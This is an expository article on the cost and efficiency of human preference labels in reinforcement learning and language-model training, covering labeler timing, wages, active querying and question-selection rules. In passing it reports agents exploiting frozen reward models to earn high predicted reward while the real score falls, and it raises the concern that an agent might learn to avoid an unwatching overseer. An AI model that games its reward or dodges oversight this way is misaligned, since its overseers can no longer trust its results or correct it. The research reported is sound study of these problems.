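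No process has to wait for the others. The program requests comparisons most often at the beginning, when the reward model is untrained, and less often as training continues. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained agent moving at random.

The labelers were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. For Atari games, they also had to play the game for five minutes first. They saw two clips of 1 to 2 seconds and chose the one in which "better things happen", judging only what they saw. As in Ibarz and colleagues' later experiments, they could also declare a tie or skip a pair. Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average. To allow for mistakes, the reward model was trained as if 10% of the answers were random, so the predicted probability that a labeler would choose a given clip never fell below 5%.

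Christiano and colleagues removed other clues about the goal. They blacked out the score in the games, hid the end of each game from the agent, and stopped the robot simulator from ending an attempt when the robot fell over. An agent can learn from such endings that something went wrong.

On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 labels from a simulated teacher, they did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewards behaviour that usually comes just before a success.

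Depending on the task, real people were between half as efficient and as efficient as the simulated teacher, so a task that needed 700 simulated labels might need up to 1,400 human ones. On the four-legged robot, people did better than the simulated teacher, apparently because the instructions told them to prefer clips where the robot stood upright. These comparisons are rough because each task had only one run with human labels, against an average of five runs for the simulated teacher. For two tasks, one of the researchers did the labeling because time was short.

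The seven Atari games were harder. People gave about 5,500 labels per game, and the agent trained for 50 million steps. With a simulated teacher, agents came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning in *BeamRider* and *Pong*, even with only 3,300 labels. They also came close in *Seaquest* and *Q\*bert* but learned more slowly, and in *Space Invaders* and *Breakout* they improved a lot but didn't match it. Human labels usually worked as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels.

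Two games departed from this pattern. In *Q\*bert*, the agent trained by people never finished the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In *Enduro*, an agent scores by overtaking other cars, which rarely happens when it drives at random, so the simulated teacher had little to reward. The contractors preferred any progress towards a car ahead, and their agent beat the one trained on the true score.

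The method's main purpose is to teach behaviour for which nobody has written a reward. The researchers taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. They used another 800 to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an *Enduro* agent to drive level with other cars. They made these comparisons themselves. Since these tasks have no true score, the evidence of success is a set of videos.

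### Why clips, and why labels throughout training

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using a simulated teacher. In the robot tasks, replacing clips with single frames reduced performance so much that they would have needed many more comparisons to make up for it. Single frames would not have saved much time either, because people need a moment to understand any scene and so take almost as long to judge a very short clip as a slightly longer one. Beyond a certain length, judging time grows in proportion to the length of the clip. Longer clips give the reward model more information per answer but less per frame. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length, so that understanding the scene would not take up most of that time.

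They also tested a teacher that gave each clip's exact total reward instead of picking the better of two clips. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, even though a score contains more information. The size of the rewards varied greatly in those tasks, which made them hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better. Human scores would be less exact than this teacher's, because people found it much harder to score clips consistently than to compare them.

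The most important experiment for planning human work tested when to collect labels. Agents did poorly when all the labels came from the beginning of training, because the reward model was trained only on early behavior and so captured only part of the goal. In *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

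Ibarz and colleagues took finished reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. Performance did not improve significantly in any game. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* the new agents did much worse, because they found behaviour that earned high predicted rewards but lowered the real score. When people label throughout training, such behaviour soon appears in the clips they see, and they can mark it as bad.

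A laboratory therefore can't collect all its labels before training begins, but it doesn't need someone on duty all the time. In the runs with human labels, Ibarz and colleagues' annotators worked about every six hours, after roughly every 12 of the 500 rounds of training, for about 42 sessions over ten days. If the 6,300 labels after the initial batch were spread evenly, each session would produce 150 labels and take 12 minutes.

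### $25 of computing and $36 of labour

Christiano and colleagues estimated that training one Atari agent took about a day on a rented machine and cost around $25 in computing. Providing about 5,000 labels took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further already had diminishing value, because computing cost about as much as feedback from non-experts.

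The arithmetic supports them at those prices. Even a method that needed no labels would have cut the total only from $61 to $25, less than a threefold saving. This result depends heavily on pay, however. According to Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, people who train AI models earned an average of $31 an hour in early 2026, ranging from $12 to more than $200. AITraining.jobs gives $90 an hour for mathematics and science, which is also the average Mercor reports for its own contractors.

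| Pay per hour | Labour for 5 hours | Total with $25 of computing | Saved by halving the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage, 2017 | $36 | $61 | $18 |
| $31 | $155 | $180 | $78 |
| $90 | $450 | $475 | $225 |

At $90 an hour, halving the number of labels saves nine times the computing bill, even at 2017 computing prices. The conclusion therefore does not hold for a small model that needs expert judgement.

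Judging *Pong* takes no expertise. The tasks that do need experts now mostly involve large language models, whose training uses far more computing. In the Mechanize estimate described earlier, the computing for one training task costs about as much as the task itself, so saving labels alone can again cut the total by only about half.

### Demonstrations and a smaller label budget

Because a beginner may do nothing worth preferring, Ibarz and colleagues began with recorded games by an expert tester. The agent first learned to imitate the tester, people compared clips of the result, and reinforcement learning then continued with the learned reward. (PEBBLE, a later method, uses intrinsic rewards to get more varied behaviour before the first comparison.)

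At 15 steps a second, the recordings range from 12 minutes for *Breakout* and *Private Eye* to 84 minutes for *Q\*bert*, and average 37 minutes per game. Ibarz and colleagues assumed that a person gives 750 labels an hour, or one every 4.8 seconds, so an average set of recordings took as long as labeling about 470 comparisons. In *Q\*bert*, recordings combined with the smallest label budget beat the largest label budget alone, and took 2.9 hours of human time instead of 9.1.

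Fewer recordings might have been enough, since performance already improved significantly with only a fifth of them, typically a single game. However, the estimate includes only the time spent playing, not the practice that made the tester an expert.

The program also generated labels from the recordings without further human work. For each of the 500 initial comparisons, it paired each of the two clips with a random clip from the tester's games and marked the tester's clip as better, which gave 1,000 extra labels. These labels helped in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where an agent has to explore a lot before it scores. They hurt performance in *Breakout* because the tester never used the best strategy, sending the ball behind the wall. Across the nine games, the worst result with recordings, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons was better than the median result with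 6,800 comparisons alone.

Most of these figures come from a simulated teacher. Agents trained on the same number of labels from real people did about as well in most games and better in *BeamRider*, but clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were wrong, which made little difference except in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The larger problem was that people rewarded what they thought would help the agent. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they marked clips down when the character died, though the game has no such penalty, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. The same tendency had helped Christiano and colleagues' agents in *Enduro*, but its effects in these other games show that experimenters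 can't assume well-meant hints will reduce the number of labels needed.

The learning algorithm also affects how well an agent performs with a given number of labels. With simulated labels and no recordings, Ibarz and colleagues' agents scored about 3,000 in *BeamRider* after 6,800 comparisons, while Christiano and colleagues' agents scored 10,000 after 5,500. In *Enduro*, Ibarz and colleagues' agents scored 1,600 and Christiano and colleagues' scored 0. The two groups used almost the same reward model but different reinforcement-learning algorithms, so a label count is informative only when the algorithm is also known.

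### From video clips to texts

A language model can learn from comparisons in the same way. Its policy picks the next token, each token is one step, and the reward model scores the finished text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They maximized

**R = r − β ln(π / ρ)**

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the current policy writes this text, and ρ is the probability that the original model would have written it. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model, and β sets its strength. It keeps the text coherent, and it also keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which people trained the reward model.

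The policy and the reward model both started from a network that had already learned English from millions of web pages, so the labels only had to convey what people liked. For a simple matter of style, 5,000 labels were enough. Labelers read the beginning of a passage and four continuations, then picked the most cheerful continuation or, in another task, the most vividly descriptive. The policy wrote 2 million continuations during reinforcement learning, 400 for every label. People preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% to 88% of the time, and models trained with 20,000 labels did no better.

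When a labeler chooses among four texts instead of comparing two, each reading of the passage yields up to 2 bits of information instead of 1.

Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 labels to train a model to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, but many of these labels rewarded the wrong behaviour. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences, in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labelers had to penalize inaccuracy, and those in a hurry probably favoured copied sentences because they are easy to check. Labelers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that they were not judging what they should.

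Continuous labeling had made such errors hard to catch. By the time the researchers identified a careless worker, the reward model had often already learned from that person's answers. But collecting labels only at the start did not work well enough either. In summarizing Reddit posts, the model trained with continuous labels beat the one trained only on initial labels in 64% of direct comparisons, according to the detailed results (the paper's introduction gives 71%). Ziegler and colleagues recommended a compromise of collecting a batch of labels, training the reward model and then the policy, and collecting the next batch from the new policy.

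For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained their labelers, answered questions in a shared chat room, and checked how often labelers agreed with the researchers. They agreed 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Using 64,832 comparisons, the team trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on comparisons also summarized news articles well, without any labels for news.

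Comparing texts carefully takes far longer than judging clips. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports 2.5 minutes to read a passage and another 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. When labelers compared three summaries in all possible pairs, they read the passage only once, so each comparison took 2.3 minutes including its share of the reading. Writing a summary took 6.5 minutes including the reading. At 2.3 minutes each, a person makes 26 comparisons an hour. Three summaries can be ranked in six ways, so each set of three comparisons carries at most log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, or about 22 bits an hour, compared with a few hundred for Atari clips.

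At this speed, Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons would have taken about 2,500 hours, consistent with the "thousands of labeler hours" they reported. At 2026 rates of $31 to $90 an hour, that labour would cost $77,000 to $224,000. Reinforcement learning for their larger model took about 320 days on a single graphics processor, or roughly $15,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Labour was therefore several times as expensive as one training run, though the same labels could be used for many runs.

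A project needs labels for evaluation as well as training. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* counts 92,842 usable comparisons in the training part of the published summary data, which includes a batch not used for the reward models, and another 84,625 in the parts meant mainly for evaluation.

| Project | Labels for training | One label |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | 700 | Better of two clips |
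| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 per game | Better of two clips |
| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari | 1,133 to 6,800 per game | Better of two clips |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 5,000 | Best of four short continuations |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 60,000 | Best of four summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | Better of two summaries |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless answers (2022) | 160,800 | Better of two answers |

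The figure for Anthropic comes from *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), which used this collection in its experiments four years later. It used DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on reward models often starts from existing comparisons. *RightDiff* (2026) took its training pairs from four public collections covering conversation, mathematics and code. A large language model, Qwen3.5, rather than a person, explained how the two answers in each pair differed, wrote criteria for a good answer, applied them, and picked a winner. To check these explanations, the researchers discarded pairs where the model's choice contradicted the existing label, which left about 109,000 pairs.

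The number of "preference pairs" in such work does not measure how many judgements people made. One of the four collections, with 80,000 pairs, was assembled using both automatic filters and human checks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the origin of the labels in recent tests for reward models. Some come from a single person, some from a majority vote, some from people working with an AI, and some from upvotes on social media, which required no labeling time from the researchers.

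Reports on whole models can be even less specific about human work. According to Zhu and Kang, MiniMax reported about 140,000 training samples and $500,000 in computing costs for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model, but did not detail the cost of labeling. If people had labeled every sample at the $100 each that Zhu and Kang assume, the data would have cost $14 million.

New human comparisons are expensive partly because people disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends three annotators per pair and a final set of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs. It puts the price at $2 to $5 per comparison, which fits the timings from the book project, since 2.3 minutes of work costs $1.20 at $31 an hour and $3.45 at $90. The handbook also advises discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement, which leaves only unanimous pairs when there are three annotators.

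If any two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, as the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study did, three annotators will all agree on about 60%. To end up with 100,000 pairs on which all three agree, a laboratory would have to collect 504,000 judgements. If the handbook's price is for one person's judgement, these would cost $1 million to $2.5 million. The handbook puts the cost of an AI judge at a tenth of the human price, which is much of the reason people use AI judges.

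Long, technical answers take more time to judge and require higher-paid people. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) employed 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare AI-written research reports, with at least three judging each pair. If each comparison takes 15 minutes and the judges earn $90 an hour, one label based on three votes costs about $68. At the same wage, a 4-second comparison of video clips costs 10 cents.

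Laboratories also pay experts to write answers and to grade work against written criteria. OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer specialist questions, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Each answer took about two hours and so cost about $200. Mercor's contractors use detailed criteria to grade tasks such as a financial memo or a legal brief, Fortune (2026) reported in January. At that time the company said it paid an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total. By late November the average rate had risen only to $90, but daily payments had passed $4 million. If the averages apply to all this work, the company went from buying about 23,000 hours of work a day to more than 44,000.

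## Choosing which questions to put to the person

A person's answer is wasted if the reward model could have predicted it, or if the agent would act the same way whatever the answer was. People can answer only a few hundred questions an hour, so a program that picks good questions could train an equally good policy with less human time. Picking them is difficult because the program has to estimate how useful an answer will be before anyone gives it.

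### Paying to see a reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a workshop in 2016, put a price on every label. In each step, the agent picks an action and decides whether to look at the reward. Each look costs c, the query cost. The agent tries to maximize

**total = Σ (rₜ − c · iₜ)**

where rₜ is the reward in step t, and iₜ is 1 if the agent looks and 0 if it doesn't. Rewards count even when the agent doesn't look, just as a drug helps or harms a patient even if nobody pays a doctor to check. The price c has the same units as the reward, so a designer has to decide how much task reward a few seconds of a person's time are worth.

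The simplest case is a bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses among K actions, each with a fixed but unknown average reward. The best plan is to ask the person what the reward was for some number of rounds and then never ask again. If asking isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile later, because the agent will have learned nothing new and will have fewer rounds left in which to use the answer.

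Calculating when to stop is much harder. The value of one answer depends on which further answers the agent will request, so an exact calculation has to cover every combination of results. If each reward is 0 or 1, the number of combinations grows roughly as n²ᴷ for n rounds and K actions. Krueger and colleagues used 10,000 rounds and six actions in one test, which gives about 10⁴⁸ combinations.

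The usual shortcuts fail too. Optimistic algorithms assume an unfamiliar action is good until they see otherwise. Thompson sampling draws one plausible guess about all the rewards and acts as if it were true. In both cases the agent plans as if it already knew the rewards, so it never asks the person about them. An agent that considers only the next answer does ask, but it stops too early, because a single answer rarely changes which action seems best.

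Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb, the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent looks if

**c · m < α · L**

where m is a rough estimate of how many answers it would take for the second-best action to catch up with the best. L is the reward the agent expects to lose if it settles on its current favourite for all remaining rounds, and α is a setting. In bandits with 10,000 rounds and prices of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it worked fairly well at both prices. Rules that ignored the price sometimes did badly.

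### When asking stops paying

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5 per round, and the agent knows this. Action B gives a reward of either 1 or 0. It is equally likely to be a good action, which gives 1 in 80% of rounds, or a bad one, which gives 1 in 20%. B's expected reward is therefore also 0.5, so an agent that never observes B's reward can expect 0.5 per round whichever action it chooses.

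Suppose the agent tries B once and looks. Half the time it sees a 1, which raises the chance that B is good to 80% and B's expected reward to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it sees a 0, B's expected reward falls to 0.32 and the agent switches to A. Looking adds 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09 to the expected reward of every later round. If looking subtracts 0.5 from the total reward, it is worthwhile when at least six rounds follow.

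A second question is harder to justify. If the agent has seen a 1 and then sees a 0, the chance that B is good returns to 50%, which makes B exactly as attractive as A again. So the second answer cannot improve the agent's choice by itself. Only two zeros in a row would make switching better, and the agent may have to ask the person for both.

| What the agent has seen of B | Expected pay of B | Rounds needed for another look at a price of 0.5 | Rounds needed at a price of 1 |
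|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 7 | 13 |
| A single 1 | 0.68 | 25 | 48 |
| A single 0 | 0.32 | 31 | 54 |

The number of rounds includes the one in which the agent looks. With 20 rounds and a price of 0.5, the agent should look once and then stop, whatever it sees. This raises its expected total from 10 to 11.21. If the agent has seen a 1 and has 30 rounds left, another look raises its expected total by 0.16 after subtracting the price. An agent that considered only the next answer would assign that look a value of zero and stop.

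### Rewards that are never worth learning

Outside bandit problems, an agent can also save labels by not asking about rewards that don't affect any decision. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) illustrates this with two small environments. In Late Fork, the agent walks down a corridor with only one action per step, then chooses between two actions at the end. In Early Fork, it makes the choice first, and each option leads into its own corridor.

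In Late Fork, the agent receives the same corridor rewards whichever action it chooses at the end, so it never needs to know them. In Early Fork, the corridor rewards determine which corridor is better, so each one may matter. If four corridor steps come before the late fork, an agent that asks about each reward once needs six answers from the person, but only two can affect its choice. Learning a reward model that is accurate everywhere would require all six.

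Krueger and colleagues tested a rule based on this idea. For each action in each situation, the rule estimates how much better an agent would do if it knew that one reward, and the agent looks more often where this estimate is high. The rule worked well in an environment like Late Fork. In a ten-step chain with a reward only at the end, it made the agent look too often, and a rule that used simulation to choose a fixed number of looks did better. When the penalty for looking was high, an agent that never looked did remarkably well in the chain.

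Schulze and Evans tried to get closer to the exact solution. Their algorithm, BAMCP++, simulates many possible futures, each starting from a guess about the environment that fits what the agent has seen. The simulated agents learn from the answers they receive, so the algorithm can weigh the penalty for asking against the benefit of better decisions afterwards. An earlier version, BAMCP, hardly ever asked, because its simulated agents didn't use the answers and so gained nothing from them.

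| Task | BAMCP++ | Look on the first few visits | Mind-changing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random environments | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, 30 attempts | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Late Fork, 50 attempts | 46.3 at best for any rule; 45.2 for BAMCP++ | 46.3 | 41.7 |
| Early Fork, 50 attempts, longer version | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

The numbers are average returns after subtracting 0.5 for each look. BAMCP++ did best on the random environments, which had only five states and three actions. On the last task, which had ten states, it did clearly worse than the simple rule of looking on the first few visits, even though it ran 200,000 simulations before every decision. A video game has far too many states for this method.

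### When nobody is there to judge

Sometimes an agent can't get a label just by paying for it. A household robot may have to wait until its owner comes home. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe such cases mathematically. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an environment, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. The monitor determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward or only a symbol, ⊥, which means "unobservable". The agent maximizes

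**Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (rₜᴱ + rₜᴹ)**

where rₜᴱ is the environment's reward, seen or unseen, and rₜᴹ is the monitor's reward, which is negative if monitoring has a cost.

If the robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody objects, but the spill still counts against it. The robot therefore should not treat silence as approval or learn to avoid its owner. It can also plan ahead, for instance by saving an unfamiliar chore until the owner is home. Active reinforcement learning is the special case of this problem in which the agent can always see the reward if it accepts a penalty.

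*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a corridor to show why this planning is difficult. The corridor has a small coin near the agent and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be valuable, so it takes the nearer one and skips the button. It never sees the reward, so it never lowers its estimate and takes the small coin every time. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push it during training to learn this.

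Their solution separates exploring from collecting reward. The agent finds the combination of situation and action that it has tried least often, and N is the number of times it has tried it. If ln t / N is above a threshold after t steps, the agent goes to that situation and tries that action, even if it expects a low reward. Otherwise, it takes the action that seems best. Because ln t grows slowly, these exploratory steps become rarer but never stop. The method reaches an optimal policy in the long run if the agent can observe every reward under some condition.

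Some rewards may never be visible to the agent. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) makes the agent pessimistic about these rewards and gives the first bound on how well such an agent performs after a limited number of steps. All this work used environments small enough for a program to list every state. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) extended it to larger environments, where the agent estimates unseen rewards from similar situations in which it saw the reward.

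### Scoring candidate questions

When a person compares clips, a program usually draws candidate pairs from the agent's past behaviour, scores each pair, and sends the highest-scoring pairs to the person. To calculate the scores, it can train K reward models from different random starting points. Model k predicts the probability pₖ that the person will choose clip 1, and p̄ is the average of these predictions.

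One rule picks the pairs on which the models disagree most, measured by the variance of their predictions:

**D = (1/K) Σ (pₖ − p̄)²**

Another method picks the pairs whose answers are least predictable, as measured by the entropy H(p̄). This is the formula H(p) from the first section, with the predicted probability p̄ in place of the error rate p.

Entropy needs only one reward model, because p̄ can be a single prediction. The expected value of information is closer to what the designer wants, but harder to calculate:

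**V = (expected return if the agent gets the answer) − (expected return if it doesn't)**

In a hypothetical example, a four-legged robot has recently learned to walk. Two reward models, considered equally likely to be right, make predictions about three pairs of clips.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Disagreement D | Entropy H | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two almost identical steps | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.00 bit | 0 |
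| Rolling or crawling | 5% | 75% | 0.12 | 0.97 bits | 0 |
| Long or short strides | 30% | 80% | 0.06 | 0.99 bits | 0.16 |

Only the question about strides can change what the robot does. Choosing by entropy would put the question about the identical steps first, even though the person's answer would be random. The question about rolling or crawling would be favoured if questions were chosen by disagreement, but the robot no longer does either.

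The value of 0.16 follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Long strides are worth 0.85 less than short ones under model 1 and 1.39 more under model 2, so on average long strides look 0.27 better. The person has a 45% chance of choosing short strides. Model 1 would then become more credible, and short strides would look 0.35 better. The agent would switch to short strides, so the expected gain is 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.16 each time it faces this choice. Real tasks rarely allow this calculation, because a program would have to work out how each possible answer would change the whole policy.

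### Pairs that people cannot tell apart

Volume removal, a popular rule in robotics at the time, looks for questions whose answers would rule out as many possible reward functions as possible. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that its ideal question is a useless one, which asks the person to compare a clip with itself. In practice, the search usually settles on a different question, but often a bad one, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

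They recommended information gain, which subtracts the person's own uncertainty from the unpredictability of the answer:

**I = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)**

In the robot example, the question about identical steps scores 0 bits, the one about strides 0.19, and the one about rolling or crawling 0.42. Choosing by information gain therefore avoids the question whose answer would provide no information, but the question about rolling or crawling still ranks highest, even though it no longer matters to the robot.

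Choosing questions by information gain also leads to a simple stopping rule. The program subtracts each question's price from its information gain, and stops asking when the difference is not positive for any question. Bıyık and colleagues proved that looking one question ahead is enough here, unlike in the bandit example, because a question never provides more information after other answers than it would have at the start, whereas its effect on the agent's choices can grow.

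They tested the rule with 15 people in simulations and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the resulting behaviour. Bıyık's later overview, *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, reports a tenfold improvement in data efficiency over methods of the time such as volume removal. Those methods are a weak baseline. Compared with random questions, information gain only slightly reduced simulated users' wrong answers. The rewards in these experiments were also weighted sums of a few features, which makes uncertainty much easier to estimate than in a neural network.

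*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested selection rules with neural networks on a simulated four-legged robot. Selecting by disagreement or by entropy worked better than random choice. Selecting pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. In one test with 2,000 questions, disagreement and entropy led to more ties than random choice, but the agents still performed better.

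This advantage may be smaller with people, because a person may watch two similar clips several times and then guess, while a simulated teacher recognises a tie instantly. Lee and colleagues also found that performance often fell when the simulated teacher made mistakes, for example in 10% of its answers.

### Questions about behaviour the agent has given up

Christiano and colleagues, however, found that selecting questions by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes such failures to a mismatch between the questions and the current policy. The replay buffer still holds clips from early in training, and the reward models may disagree most about these, so the person spends time judging behavior the agent no longer shows. The answers make the reward model more accurate overall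 but barely improve the policy.

Hu and colleagues first showed this in a simple navigation task, where most of the pairs selected by disagreement or at random lay outside the area the agent was currently visiting. Their remedy, QPA, draws pairs at random from only the most recent behaviour, typically the last ten attempts. It also takes half of the agent's training data from these attempts and cuts each labelled clip into many shorter ones to give the reward model more training examples.

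With the same number of simulated labels, QPA outperformed PEBBLE, which selected pairs by disagreement, on all six simulated movement tasks. It also outperformed SURF, which adds to PEBBLE by letting the reward model label some pairs itself. Performance declined when Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer. In tests of its separate parts, the method needed both recent questions and recent training data to work well, so the better questions were only part of the reason for the improvement.

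An agent that asks only about recent behaviour may stop improving once the labels run out, as QPA did on some tasks after at first learning faster than an agent with the true reward. On-policy methods automatically avoid the mismatch between the questions and the agent's current behaviour, but they need many more environment steps.

The same principle helps when labels come from slow calculations. Eberhard, Metni and colleagues (2022), in *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to modify molecules, where calculating one reward took seconds to minutes. They trained a reward model on a small initial data set, then calculated exact rewards for a few of the states the agent had recently visited and used them to update the model. They found these updates crucial, because the agent moves away from the states in the initial data as its policy improves.

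### Unreliable measures of uncertainty

All these scores depend on how well a program can measure its own uncertainty. PEBBLE used three reward models in Hu and colleagues' comparison. If their predictions followed a normal distribution, a variance estimated from three of them would have a standard error as large as the true variance. A program that picks the highest-scoring questions from a large pool therefore picks partly by chance. More reward models would reduce this error but take more computation to train, and they could still all make the same mistake because they learn from the same labels.

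Krueger and colleagues had a similar problem. With their value-of-information rule, the agent asked too few questions early on, when answers are most useful. The rule estimated the value of learning a reward from a single guess about the environment, and in many such guesses the reward did not matter. They suggested averaging over more guesses.

### Asking only when progress stalls

A program can also decide when to ask without estimating how much it would learn from the answer. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) proposes a method for robots called SPARQ. The robot asks for help if its performance drops by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps, as long as it has questions left in its budget. After each question, it waits for a while before asking another. The teacher answers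 by supplying the robot's next action.

They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, with 50,000 steps of training and a simulated teacher.

| When the robot asks | Share of question budget used | Questions per success | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0 | 61% |
| At random | 12.6% | 0.63 | 100% |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 13.2% | 0.66 | 100% |
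| At every step | 26.6% | 1.33 | 100% |

SPARQ used half as many questions as asking at every step, but asking at random times did the same with slightly fewer. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, and say that SPARQ spread its questions more evenly. The robot that asked at every step needed only 1.33 answers per success, so its attempts apparently lasted little more than one step, and the timing of questions could hardly matter. The experiment supports asking less often, but it doesn't show that stalled progress is a good signal for when to ask.

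### Choosing which texts to compare

Good selection could save more human time with texts than with video clips, because comparing texts takes longer. Each comparison of texts costs about $1.20 even at $31 an hour. Suppose a language model writes 32 answers of 500 tokens each, and a program scores them in 16 pairs and shows a person only the best pair. At $15 per million tokens, the 30 extra answers cost about $0.23. Ignoring the cost of scoring, this pays off if it reduces the number of comparisons needed by at least 16%.

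Training several large reward models to measure disagreement may take too much compute, which is one reason Hu and colleagues use only one. Measuring a single model's entropy takes less, but entropy is high for texts the model has not learned to judge and also for texts that people find equally good. Google DeepMind tested selection by uncertainty on language models in a 2026 study of label efficiency.

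Language-model developers usually collect labels in batches. The 100 highest-scoring pairs may all concern the same weakness, in which case the answers after the first few add little. Bıyık's group developed methods that pick informative pairs that differ from one another. In robot simulations, these methods learned quickly and took much less time to generate questions than a program that chose them one by one.

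A program that selects questions from an existing collection, such as Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, is limited to texts that older models wrote.

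## How much each additional label improves the agent

An agent usually learns a lot from its first few thousand labels and much less from the next few thousand. How soon the gains shrink depends on the training algorithm as well as the task. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of training a language model at Google DeepMind. The best one needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what the standard one achieved with 200,000. At 2.3 minutes per comparison, the pace of the book-summary project, 20,000 comparisons would take about 770 hours of human work and 200,000 would take about 7,700.

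### Why the curve flattens

Suppose a language model has written a huge number of answers, and a program uses people's comparisons between pairs of them to find the best ones. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so no program can do better than pick the best of those 2M. Outstanding answers are rare, so increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to 10,000 raises this limit only slightly, from the best of 2,000 answers to the best of 20,000.

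Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, turned this argument into an upper limit. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

**gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})**

The gain is the improvement over an average answer, and p is the share of all answers relevant to a given question. K is how far the trained policy π may move from the original model ρ, measured as the average of ln(π / ρ). With p = 1 and no restriction on K, the limit grows as follows.

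| Comparisons | Largest possible gain | Added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90 σ | |
| 10,000 | 4.45 σ | 0.55 σ |
| 100,000 | 4.94 σ | 0.49 σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39 σ | 0.45 σ |

The step from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 labels. The step from 100,000 to a million takes 900,000 and adds less.

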